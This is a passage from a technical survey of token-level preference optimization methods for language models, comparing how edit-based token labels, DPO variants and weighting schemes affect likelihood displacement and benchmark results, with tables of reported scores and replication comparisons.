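A token with D = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.8, one with D = 0.5 gets 0, and one with D = 0.1 gets −0.8. Yoon and colleagues compared this continuous reward with a fixed reward of +1, 0 or −1, training 7-billion-parameter models on the Anthropic dialogues and averaging three runs. On MT-Bench, TLCR scored 5.04, the fixed version 4.89, PPO with an ordinary reward model 4.68 and DPO 4.33. GPT-4 also judged TLCR's answers better than the fixed version's in 61% of 805 comparisons, a clear margin for a test of that size.

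Yoon and colleagues ran another control to separate the effect of the edited text from the effect of the token labels. They trained an ordinary reward model on pairs made of a rejected response and its GPT-4 correction, with one label per response, and ran PPO against it. This scored 4.21, below the 4.68 that PPO reached with the original pairs. The corrected pairs were therefore not better data on their own here, and the gain depended on the token labels. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, DPO did slightly better when GPT-4.1 was told to edit minimally (86.8% against 84.1%), a difference of five answers.

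TLCR also needs both positive and negative rewards. When Yoon and colleagues removed the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer responses, which collected more positive rewards. When they removed the positive rewards, it wrote shorter responses, which incurred fewer penalties. In both cases, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. This happens because PPO adds up token rewards, so a bias in their average acts as a reward or a penalty for length.

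RLMEC starts from wrong solutions to reasoning problems. Claude 2 first finds the earliest wrong step, then rewrites the solution from there with as few changes as possible. A smaller model learns both tasks and becomes the reward model. It reads the question, the reference solution and the policy's attempt, and the reward for each token is

$$r_t=\mathrm{clip}\bigl(P(y^t)-0.5\bigr),$$

where P is the probability that the reward model would write this token in its own rewrite. In wrong solutions, clipping limits the reward to between −0.1 and 0, so tokens that the reward model would keep get nothing and tokens that it would replace get a penalty. In right solutions, the limits are 0 and 0.5. For example, a token with P = 0.05 in a wrong solution gets −0.1, and one with P = 0.9 gets 0 there but 0.4 in a right solution. A correct token can still draw the full penalty if the reward model considers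 several phrasings equally good, since P = 0.3 also gives −0.1. Training the reward model to copy as much as possible should make this uncommon.

The policy also learns to imitate the corrected solution. This second loss uses a Levenshtein alignment to find the replaced and added tokens, and multiplies the weight of all other tokens by a penalty factor. Chen, Zhou and colleagues removed each part in turn from their 13-billion-parameter model (accuracy in percent):

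| Variant | ECQA (common sense) | ARC (science) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| No token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Imitation only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| No imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

Without imitation, the model's arithmetic collapsed. Token-level supervision raised or lowered the scores by less than one point, and each test has a standard error of about 0.9 to 1.6 points. The model seems to have gained mainly from practising corrected versions of its own solutions. The full method averaged 68.6% on the four question-answering tests, compared with 66.4% for DPO, and 44.3% on the four mathematics tests, compared with 30.1% for DPO. The DPO run is a poor baseline for judging the value of edits because it lowered the model's mathematics score from 41.0%.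 Chen, Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop to low-quality training pairs.

### Updating only at the first wrong token

No one has to write a correction if a program can recognize the error. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language confusion, in which a model answering in Korean, for example, switches to another language. A program finds the first token in the wrong language and takes the N most probable tokens at that position. It continues each candidate for three more tokens and checks whether the result is in the right language. *TLPO* then trains the policy only at that position, using a PPO-style update with a KL penalty.

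The advantage of each candidate token is its probability times the difference between its reward and the probability-weighted average reward, scaled so that the absolute values of the advantages sum to 1. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is in the wrong language, so its reward is −1 and the others' rewards are +1. The average reward is −0.11, and the advantages are −0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The advantages of the two acceptable tokens have the same 3 to 1 ratio as their probabilities, which is how Choo and colleagues try to preserve what the model already knew.

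This method has more alternatives at the error than an edited pair, which has only one. The method also leaves the rest of the response out of the loss. But it depends on a mechanical check that works within a few tokens, and no such check exists for errors like a wrong city or an unhelpful explanation.

### Where edit labels go wrong

An edit can introduce a new error. Suppose the editor who corrects "Lyon" also changes 1889 to 1887, the year construction began. The alignment marks "1887" as a correction and "1889" as an error, so dense DPO gives the new mistake the same fivefold emphasis as the real correction. In Lai and colleagues' work, an expert discarded about 9% of the pairs that GPT-4.1 generated, which gives a rough idea of how often an automatic pipeline fails in one specialized domain.

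When a correction only inserts tokens, no token in the rejected response gets a negative label. For example, if a child says that apples are blue and the model answers "That is right", a minimal correction is "That is not right". The word "right" made the answer sycophantic, but TD-DPO counts it as shared and halves its weight from the 1 it would have in plain DPO.

A response that stops too early has a similar problem. If the better version continues for another sentence, the error is the early end token. But the better version also ends with an end token, so an alignment will usually match the two and mark them as shared.

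Correcting factual errors also can't teach a model to mention something it left out. On a GPT-4-judged test of image conversation, RLHF-V scored 75.3 for detailed description, down from 79.7 for Muffin, while the informativeness score on another test rose from 33.4 to 40.0. The evidence is mixed, but a model trained only to remove errors may well learn to describe less.

**One mistake can force several edits.** Suppose a solution contains "12 × 4 = 46, and 46 + 10 = 56". Correcting it gives "12 × 4 = 48, and 48 + 10 = 58", which changes three numbers. Only the first was a mistake, since the second "46" was copied correctly and 56 is the right sum of 46 and 10. Aligning the two versions labels all three as errors, so training also penalizes the policy for reasoning correctly from a wrong number. RLMEC has Claude 2 find the first wrong step, but the token penalties still cover whatever the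 reward model would rewrite after it. TLPO avoids the problem by training only at the first error.

**Editors change style.** In an example from Yoon and colleagues, the classifier marks "samoosa" as negative and "samosa" as positive. They attribute this to an apparent spelling error, but "samoosa" is a standard spelling in South African English. A model that edits toward its own habits will produce many such labels, and the loss treats them the same as factual corrections.

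Instructions to edit minimally only partly reduce this problem. The chosen and rejected responses in Lai and colleagues' training pairs had an average edit-distance similarity of 37%, compared with 22% without the instruction. For evasive replies, where the correction has to return to the original question, similarity was only 26% even with the instruction. The chosen responses were also longer, averaging 16.3 characters against 12.8 for the rejected ones. When most of a short response changes, few tokens are left to count as background, and some of the matches will be coincidences, such as a common word that plays a different role in each text.

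**The tokenizer determines what counts as a change.** In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the tokenizer splits "2008" into "20" and "08", so the alignment marks only "08" as wrong. If the year were a single token, the alignment would mark all of it. In Chinese, token boundaries often don't match where a person would make an edit, so Lai and colleagues compare characters first and then map the result onto tokens. When they compared tokens directly, the Qwen model's score fell from 92.3% to 91.8%, a difference of one answer. Choo and colleagues have to look three tokens ahead because one character can take several tokens, and a token's language may not be identifiable until the character is complete.

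### How accurate the labels are

Direct evidence is scarce, because people find it hard to label single tokens. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues checked their classifier against GPT-4's edits instead of human labels. The classifier agreed with the edits 81.4% of the time on held-out data. This measures how well it learned to reproduce GPT-4's edits, including spelling changes, but not whether those edits were right. The figure also depends on how many tokens are neutral. In the Eiffel Tower pair, 22 of the 24 tokens are unchanged, so a classifier that labeled every token neutral would score 92% on it if the test counted neutral tokens.

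Lai and colleagues checked whether sycophancy is local enough for token labels to be useful. They asked GPT-4o to mark the smallest span that made each of 503 responses sycophantic. The marked text covered a mean of 43% and a median of 40% of the response. This supports treating part of a response as background, but in answers of about a dozen characters the background is only a few words.

They also used the edits to test ConfPO, which infers weights without edits by training only on tokens to which the policy gives a below-average probability. The edited tokens had lower probabilities, averaging 0.39 compared with 0.61 for shared tokens. But when ConfPO's selection was compared with the edited tokens, its F1 score (which balances missed tokens against false alarms) was 0.63, while a random selection of the same size scored 0.59. The model had written many of the sycophantic tokens with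 high confidence.

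## Why near-identical pairs can lower the chosen response's probability

Minimal edits give precise token labels, but training on such pairs can make both the chosen and the rejected response less likely while the loss keeps improving. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Because probabilities add up to one, some other response must become more likely, and it may be worse than either. Earlier in 2024, Pal and colleagues had linked the problem to pairs that differ in few tokens in *Smaug*. The problem matters most where few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several reports that DPO tends to degrade performance in mathematics and reasoning.

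### The gradient of a one-token edit

Suppose both versions of the Eiffel Tower answer from the previous section continue with the same 50 tokens after the city. The policy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, "Lyon" 0.2 and one other token 0.1. It gives each later token a probability of 0.9 after "Paris" and 0.8 after "Lyon", with the rest going to a single alternative. The two contexts are almost the same, so a network will treat them similarly. To simplify, we assume both responses share one set of logits at each position.

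In a minimally edited pair, the gradients of the two responses cancel on the tokens before the edit. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that if the model is unsure of a correct token there, DPO does nothing to make it surer.

At the edit, let a be the chosen token, b the rejected token and π the policy's distribution. The push on the logits is

$$(e_a-\pi)-(e_b-\pi)=e_a-e_b,$$

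where e_a is 1 for token a and 0 elsewhere. Per unit of step size, this changes log π(a) by 1 − π(a) + π(b), which is +0.5 for "Paris". The change for "Lyon" is −1.5.

After the edit, the same token c follows two different contexts. Write p for the distribution after "Paris" and q for the distribution after "Lyon". The upward push in one response and the downward push in the other leave

$$(e_c-p)-(e_c-q)=q-p.$$

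The policy gives c a higher probability after "Paris" than after "Lyon", so q − p is negative for c and positive for the alternative. The update therefore lowers c's log-probability by 0.02 after "Paris" and 0.04 after "Lyon". *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives the general result that a later chosen token loses probability if its probability is at least as high after the chosen edit as after the rejected one, and every other token's probability is no higher after the chosen edit. If the policy instead gave the later chosen tokens a higher probability after "Lyon", the update would raise their probability.

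| Part of the response | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the city | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris / Lyon | +0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 tokens after the city | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total change in log-probability | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3.0 |

The chosen response has become less likely, although the update was correct at the only token that mattered. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, which is 3, so it would be equally low if the chosen response had gained 1.5 and the rejected one had lost 1.5.

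The chosen response's log-probability also has little room to rise. "Paris" can gain at most log(1/0.7) = 0.36, and the 50 later tokens at most 5.3 in total. In the earlier example, where judges agree nine times in ten, the difference had to reach 22 at β = 0.1, so at least 16 of it would have to come from lowering the rejected response's log-probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the related point that, for whole responses, the logarithm amplifies changes in small probabilities, so the rejected response can dominate the optimization.

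### Where the probability goes

With shared logits, the edited token always gains probability. In a real network it can also lose probability, because a token's logit is the dot product of a hidden vector, which encodes the context, and that token's unembedding vector. Changing the hidden vector changes the logits of all tokens at once.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the unembeddings be −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never", so that the number measures how strongly a word negates. A pair that prefers "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden value in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, away from negation. If the hidden value falls by 2, the logit of "Never" falls by 4 and that of "No" by 2, while that of "Yes" rises by 2. Starting from probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes", the result is 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The preference has become stronger, and the model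 now says "Yes". (Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes "No" up, so this outcome isn't inevitable.)

Razin and colleagues saw the same effect in real models. Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers.

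| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

Each figure is the largest drop in the preferred token's probability at any point in training. The drop in the last row is harmless because the tokens that gained probability mean the same as the preferred one. The drops occurred with a single prompt and one-token answers, so they don't require long responses or conflicting examples. They also appeared in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

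*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the chosen response's probability may fall when the two responses are similar, and that it may fall by more than the rejected one's. The margin can still grow because the loss compares ratios. In the example above, "No" lost 0.61 and "Never" only 0.10. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single gradient step on one pair also raised the likelihood of a lightly edited copy of the chosen response. By the same mechanism, lowering the probability of a rejected response that is nearly a copy of the chosen one should lower the chosen one's probability too.

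### Which kind of similarity matters

Razin and colleagues turned their analysis into a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors at the positions of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. They ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses fell, without exception, and at low scores they rose.

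Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed, failed the same test. Chosen responses gained probability at almost every level of edit distance, and the few decreases were small. This is evidence against edit distance as a general predictor, but it is probably weak evidence about minimal edits. Different models wrote the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair, so even the closest pairs are rarely copies with one word changed. High CHES scores in that dataset often came from pairs whose rejected response was longer. In the Paris pair, by contrast, H_w and H_l are nearly equal, so the score is close to zero.

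The same paper shows that training on pairs with similar meanings can make a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe request twice, labeled refusals as preferable, and trained on the resulting pairs. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so one refusal was labeled as the rejected response. Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the only goal of the training was to make the models refuse. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. For minimal edits, however, such filtering would discard the similarity that makes the labels precise.

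In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use difficult pairs instead of discarding them. They define a pair's margin as the gap between its two responses' quality ratings, which is below 1 point for about half of UltraFeedback. They trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs at each of three difficulty levels, and the results worsened as the margin shrank. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the easier pairs, starting with the largest margins, then does supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with margins below 0.5. They report that MixDPO outperformed DPO on three benchmarks judged by language models.

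A rating gap doesn't measure textual similarity, although Pang and colleagues attribute the harm from closely rated pairs to the instability of nearly identical responses. Two very different essays can earn the same rating, while the correct answer "Paris" and the incorrect answer "Lyon" should be rated far apart. Pairs with close ratings are also more likely to carry the wrong label, which could explain the harm by itself. When two responses differ by only one word, switching to supervised fine-tuning would remove the opposing pushes on the tokens after that word, but it would also remove the push against "Lyon".

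### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed a penalty that applies when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With ℓ for the summed token log-ratios of a response, their loss, DPO-Positive, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\,-\ell(y_w)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

If λ is 5, log-ratios of −0.5 and −3.5 now give 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 inside the inner brackets, while +1.5 and −1.5 still give 3. The loss is therefore lower when the chosen response has gained probability.

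While ℓ(y_w) is negative, the penalty also multiplies the upward gradient on every chosen token's log-probability by 1 + λ. The gradients on shared tokens before the edit no longer cancel, and the probabilities of shared tokens after the edit rise instead of falling. But the penalty depends only on the sum of the token log-ratios. If "Paris" has a log-ratio of −3 and the other tokens add up to +3, the penalty is zero, even though the decisive word has become about 20 times less likely.

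In Christopoulou and colleagues' test on film reviews, DPO-Positive kept the KL divergence from the reference model very low but reached lower rewards than the other methods. The pairs in that test were two independent continuations of the same opening, so few would have been near-copies. The penalty can therefore lower rewards when there is little displacement to prevent. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) also works on whole responses, but replaces the KL divergence in DPO's objective instead of adding a penalty.

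### What token-level methods change

The table shows how one gradient step changes the log-probability of the chosen response in the Paris example, per unit of step size. The TD-DPO row uses the weights from the previous section, which in the rejected response are 2 on the changed token and 0.5 on the shared tokens.

| Loss | Shared tokens before the city | "Paris" | 50 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
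| DPO | no push | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Masking shared tokens | no push | +0.50 | 0 |
| Weight of 5 on the changed token in both responses | no push | +2.50 | −1.00 |
| TD-DPO | upward | +0.86 | 0 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5, chosen response below the reference | upward | +1.20 | +4.00 |

Masking the tokens before the edit changes nothing in plain DPO, because their log-ratios are the same in both responses and already cancel. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) masks the common beginning of reasoning paths that later branch, to help the model focus on where they differ. Its loss also allows for wrong labels, but that adjustment depends on the same difference of log-ratios, so the shared tokens still cancel. The mask could matter only if another part of the loss, such as division by response length, breaks the cancellation.

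Masking the tokens after the edit removes the opposing pushes, but the loss still depends only on the difference at the edited token. When Lai and colleagues masked shared tokens in both responses, the model did barely better than with plain DPO and worse than with TD-DPO. They conclude that shared tokens are necessary "contextual anchors". Based on the gradient, a more specific reason may be that masking removes the upward push TD-DPO gives to shared words.

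A larger weight on the changed token doesn't remove the opposing pushes on the tokens after the edit. It does make the margin grow faster, so the factor σ(−m) shrinks the update sooner and the later tokens' probabilities have less time to fall. But "Paris" can't gain more than 0.36, so the weight soon acts mostly on "Lyon".

Lowering the weight on shared rejected tokens addresses the cause directly. In the example, each later token gains 0.02 from the chosen response and loses 0.04 times its weight in the rejected one, so any weight below 0.5 lets it rise. In GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues estimate this interference with gradient dot products, without assuming shared logits. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO, 2025) also lowers the weight of content that both responses share, but leaves an analysis of the gradients to future work.

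*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when the edit spans several tokens, the first token of the wrong span usually has a low probability and the rest have high ones, because they complete a phrase already begun. It argues that penalizing the later tokens as much as the first may be a mistake.

TDPO2's KL gradient pulls the policy toward the reference model along the whole rejected response. Before the edit, the two responses' log-ratios cancel, so only the KL gradient acts, and it keeps the policy from drifting. After the edit, it slows the drop in probability of the tokens the responses share. But at the edit, it also resists the change that training is meant to make. It never makes an uncertain token more certain than it was under the reference model, and it has no effect at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model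 are identical.

**A floor on chosen tokens.** TAB-PO keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on each chosen token whose probability is below a threshold τ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t:\;\pi(y_w^t\mid x,\,y_w^{<t})<\tau}-\log\pi(y_w^t\mid x,y_w^{<t}),$$

where n is the number of such tokens. Fodeh and colleagues use τ = 0.87 and λ = 0.5. This is supervised fine-tuning restricted to the uncertain tokens, wherever they are. It restores a push before the edit, reinforces "Paris" and stops later tokens from falling far. The floor still allows some displacement. If the 50 later tokens all slipped from 0.9 to 0.87, no penalty would apply, but the chosen response would be about five times less likely.

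They tested the method on extracting structured records from text, where a correct and an incorrect output may differ in one label. PV-Miner contains messages between patients and clinicians, and SciERC contains scientific text. To build a rejected output, they changed a correct one by swapping a label, altering a link between records, or adding or deleting a record. They chose the labels to swap from mistakes that the fine-tuned model had made on validation data. They trained six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, three times each. Averaging their F1 scores over the six models gives:

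| Method | PV-Miner, fine-grained labels | SciERC, relations | SciERC, coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 72.6 | 42.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 43.4 | 34.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 73.5 | 44.2 | 35.5 |
| TDPO | 72.5 | 43.5 | 34.8 |
| TAB-PO | 78.9 | 50.7 | 43.5 |

DPO barely improved on the starting model, and DPO-Positive and TDPO gave similar results. TAB-PO gained 6 to 10 points and beat every other method on these measures for every model. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model, weighting the tokens that carry labels, text spans and links added 1.5 points to the model's fine-grained label score and 0.4 and 0.7 points to the two SciERC scores.

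The ablations, on the same 3-billion-parameter model, make it harder to say why the floor works. Cutting λ to 0.1 lowered the fine-grained label score only from 78.1 to 77.0, far above DPO's 70.7. Lowering τ to 0.25 switches the floor off for most tokens, which should move the score toward DPO's, but it fell to 48.6. Either the DPO baseline ran with different settings, or training with these settings is unstable unless the floor covers many tokens.

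The ablations also don't test the floor without the preference loss, so some of the gain may come from further supervised training on hard tokens, which needs no rejected response. Fodeh and colleagues plot the margin as evidence that TAB-PO avoids lowering the probability of chosen tokens, but the margin can grow even when that probability falls. The share of chosen tokens below the threshold is better evidence. It was highest early in training and among the tokens that determine labels, text spans and links.

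## Whether token weighting beats a tuned sequence-level beta

In TAB-PO's record-extraction tests, a few tokens decide whether an output is correct. Most token-weighting methods are meant to improve instruction following in general. Three 2026 papers tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nearly the same setup. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they trained on the best and worst of the model's own responses, as ranked by a public reward model (ArmoRM or PairRM). They then tested on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

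The weighted methods in these papers usually beat DPO on at least one benchmark, but it is unclear whether they do so by weighting the right tokens. Weights can also change the effective β, and a better β might have improved DPO by as much.

### Se-DPO's gains and its fall on MT-Bench

Se-DPO, which learns its weights from implicit rewards and reference entropy, has one of the largest reported leads over DPO. With pairs ranked by ArmoRM, Zhao and colleagues report:

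| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Average length | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench score | MT-Bench win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6 | – | – | 21.4 | 7.9 | 27.5 |
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 1,837 | 36.2 | 8.2 | 46.3 |
| SimPO | 37.0 | 41.2 | 1,825 | 28.1 | 7.8 | 42.5 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.1 | 1,882 | 40.5 | 7.9 | 45.0 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 2,215 | 43.3 | 6.9 | 40.0 |

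Se-DPO's answers were about 21% longer than DPO's, but controlling for length only reduces its lead on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.8 points to 9.2. With about 800 prompts, the standard error of the difference is around 2.5 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The 7.1-point lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is a little more than twice its standard error, while the 2.8-point lead over TGDPO is within noise. With PairRM's rankings, Se-DPO led DPO by 5.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard.

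On MT-Bench, however, Se-DPO scored 1.3 points below DPO and one point below the model it started from. The drop is probably real, because even if the two models' scores on a single question typically differed by three points, the standard error over 80 questions would be only about 0.3.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the MT-Bench score averages absolute ratings, while the win rate counts pairwise victories. A model that usually answers well but sometimes fails badly can therefore win more often but score lower. This fits the PairRM run, where Se-DPO had a lower score than DPO (7.4 against 8.0) but a higher win rate (41.9% against 37.5%). It doesn't fit the ArmoRM run, where Se-DPO's win rate was also lower.

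Se-DPO's PairRM score was between 9.4 and 9.6 on writing, roleplay, STEM and humanities, and 8.1 on extraction, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics. There is no category breakdown for DPO, so we can't tell whether the low scores come from Se-DPO or from the starting model. If DPO had matched Se-DPO in the five high-scoring categories, it would have averaged about 6 in the other three, compared with 4.3 for Se-DPO.

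One plausible cause is over-optimization. The reward model ranks mostly open-ended answers, and a policy that moves too far toward its preferences may get worse at arithmetic and code. Zhao and colleagues trained all the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model at β = 0.01, but for two smaller models they used β = 0.1 and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Se-DPO's MT-Bench score didn't collapse on the smaller models. It scored 8.3 against DPO's 7.9 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and 7.9 against 8.0 on Gemma-2-2B-it. This comparison can't isolate the cause, because model size, β and the training method all changed together. Running DPO at several smaller values of β would show whether it also scores higher on AlpacaEval 2 and lower on MT-Bench.

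### Attention weights and a frequency mask

AttentionPO, which takes its weights from the reference model's attention while it judges the pair, gains on different benchmarks depending on the starting model. Huang and colleagues trained it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on a version of the same base model with supervised fine-tuning only. They evaluated each checkpoint three times. The ± values are 95% confidence intervals over those evaluations:

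| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) | Tokens per Arena-Hard answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | DPO | 21.9 ± 1.6 | 6.58 ± 0.05 | 38.3 ± 0.4 | 921 |
| Fine-tuned only | SimPO | 29.8 ± 2.5 | 6.10 ± 0.04 | 46.0 ± 1.3 | 796 |
| Fine-tuned only | AttentionPO | 21.7 ± 0.4 | 6.54 ± 0.02 | 50.8 ± 1.9 | 1,157 |
| Instruct | DPO | 49.0 ± 0.0 | 6.72 ± 0.01 | 55.3 ± 1.6 | 533 |
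| Instruct | SimPO | 57.0 ± 0.5 | 6.52 ± 0.02 | 55.9 ± 1.1 | 505 |
| Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.2 ± 0.6 | 7.14 ± 0.09 | 52.3 ± 0.7 | 553 |

On the instruction-tuned model, AttentionPO led DPO by 11 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.4 on MT-Bench, but trailed it by 3 on Arena-Hard. On the fine-tuned model, it led by 12.5 points on Arena-Hard but didn't lead on the other two. Huang and colleagues argue that verbosity doesn't explain the gains, because AttentionPO's answers aren't longer than those of the base model or the other methods. But on Arena-Hard, which they scored without length control, the fine-tuned model's answers were 26% longer with AttentionPO than with DPO, so some of its lead there may come from length.

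The frequency mask of Saini and colleagues removes about 50 very common token types, such as "the", commas and line breaks, from the DPO sum. The mask raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 50.43% to 53.06%, Arena-Hard from 34.9% to 36.5% and MT-Bench from 7.66 to 7.89. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the three scores rose by 3.1, 1.3 and 0.10 points. These gains are smaller than Se-DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but all three scores rose for both models.

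Saini and colleagues also varied which token types to remove, again on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Token types left out of the sum | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.43 |
| 50 at random | 50.18 |
| 50 of middling frequency | 49.72 |
| 50 rare ones | 49.55 |
| 25 most frequent | 48.15 |
| 50 most frequent | 53.06 |
| 100 most frequent | 42.70 |

The random mask is a very weak control because 50 random token types from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 hardly ever occur in a response, whereas the 50 most frequent make up 36% of response tokens in a held-out sample. The first four rows are therefore close to four runs of plain DPO. They differ by less than a point, which suggests that the mask's 2.6-point gain is larger than the variation between runs.

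The last three rows are harder to explain. If common tokens only add noise to the loss, leaving out half of them should give part of the gain, but it lowered the score below DPO's. Leaving out twice as many lowered it by almost eight points. The benefit appears at only one of three thresholds, and that threshold was apparently selected on the same benchmark used to report the result, so the benefit could easily disappear with another model or dataset.

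The mask also changes the scale of the loss. Removing 36% of the terms has roughly the same effect on scale as giving every token a weight of 0.64, or lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0064. The actual change is probably smaller if common tokens have smaller log-ratios. The lowest β in Saini and colleagues' sweep was 0.01, so they didn't test DPO at the value that would match the masked loss.

### When another group runs the same method

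Several of these methods have results from more than one group. The table gives each method's lead over DPO in percentage points. Because the models and tests differ, the table is more useful for checking whether a lead holds in a new setting than for judging its exact size.

| Method | Lead in its own paper | Lead when another group ran it |
|---|---|---|
| TDPO | +7.9, accuracy on the Anthropic data | −0.4, AlpacaEval 2 (Saini and colleagues); −11.3, AlpacaEval 2 (Huang and colleagues) |
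| TGDPO | up to +6.2, AlpacaEval 2; up to +4.3, Arena-Hard | +1.6, AlpacaEval 2; +0.3, Arena-Hard (Saini and colleagues) |
| TIS-DPO | +22.3, safe answers | +0.3, average of 11 capability tests (Dutulescu and colleagues) |
| TI-DPO | +4.6, average of six tests | −0.1, average of 11 capability tests (Dutulescu and colleagues); −13.6, AlpacaEval 2 (Huang and colleagues) |
| SparsePO | +0.9, Open LLM Leaderboard 2 | +1.0, AlpacaEval 2 (Saini and colleagues) |

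Every method except SparsePO, whose lead was small to begin with, did much worse against DPO when other groups tested it. The AlpacaEval 2 figures in the last column are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with length control. For SePO and OTPO, only other groups' results are available here. On AlpacaEval 2, SePO led DPO by 0.3 points in tests by Saini and colleagues, and OTPO led it by 2.2 points in tests by Huang and colleagues.

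Part of the drop may come from unfavorable settings. Huang and colleagues ran TDPO with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate that Saini and colleagues used, and with β = 0.01 instead of 0.1. The two groups' results for TDPO relative to DPO differ by 11 points, about as much as AttentionPO's lead on the same benchmark. Huang and colleagues also inspected the outputs and found more invented content in TDPO's answers to mathematics and coding questions than in DPO's. They tried two values of β and three learning rates for TI-DPO, but it still scored barely above the starting model.

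Dutulescu and colleagues ran TI-DPO without its triplet loss and AAO with fixed thresholds instead of the learned ones it normally uses. They also tested TIS-DPO on mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, although its largest gains had been in safety.

The TGDPO results in the Se-DPO paper are probably not an independent test. Zhu and colleagues reported that TGDPO gained up to 7.5 points over DPO on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, and the largest TGDPO gains in Zhao and colleagues' tables are exactly the same. Zhao and colleagues say they used the hyperparameters from the TGDPO paper, and they may well have used its published scores too. If so, the Se-DPO and DPO scores come from different groups' training and evaluation pipelines, and differences between the pipelines could account for part of Se-DPO's 9.8-point lead.

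Such differences can be large even for DPO itself. With UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM rankings, DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 38.2% in Zhao and colleagues' paper and 50.4% in Saini and colleagues' paper. This 12-point gap is larger than Se-DPO's lead over DPO. The judge matters as well. On Arena-Hard, the model before preference training scores 21.4% in Zhao and colleagues' table and 36.9% in Huang and colleagues', where GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

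The results for SimPO, which all three groups report and none of them invented, show how unstable rankings are in this setting. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, SimPO trails DPO by 1.9 points in Saini and colleagues' table, but leads it by 3.0 in Zhao and colleagues' and by 8.0 in Huang and colleagues' repeated evaluations. A new method's three-point lead over DPO in a single paper is therefore well within the range of SimPO's results across papers.

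### What a smaller β does on its own

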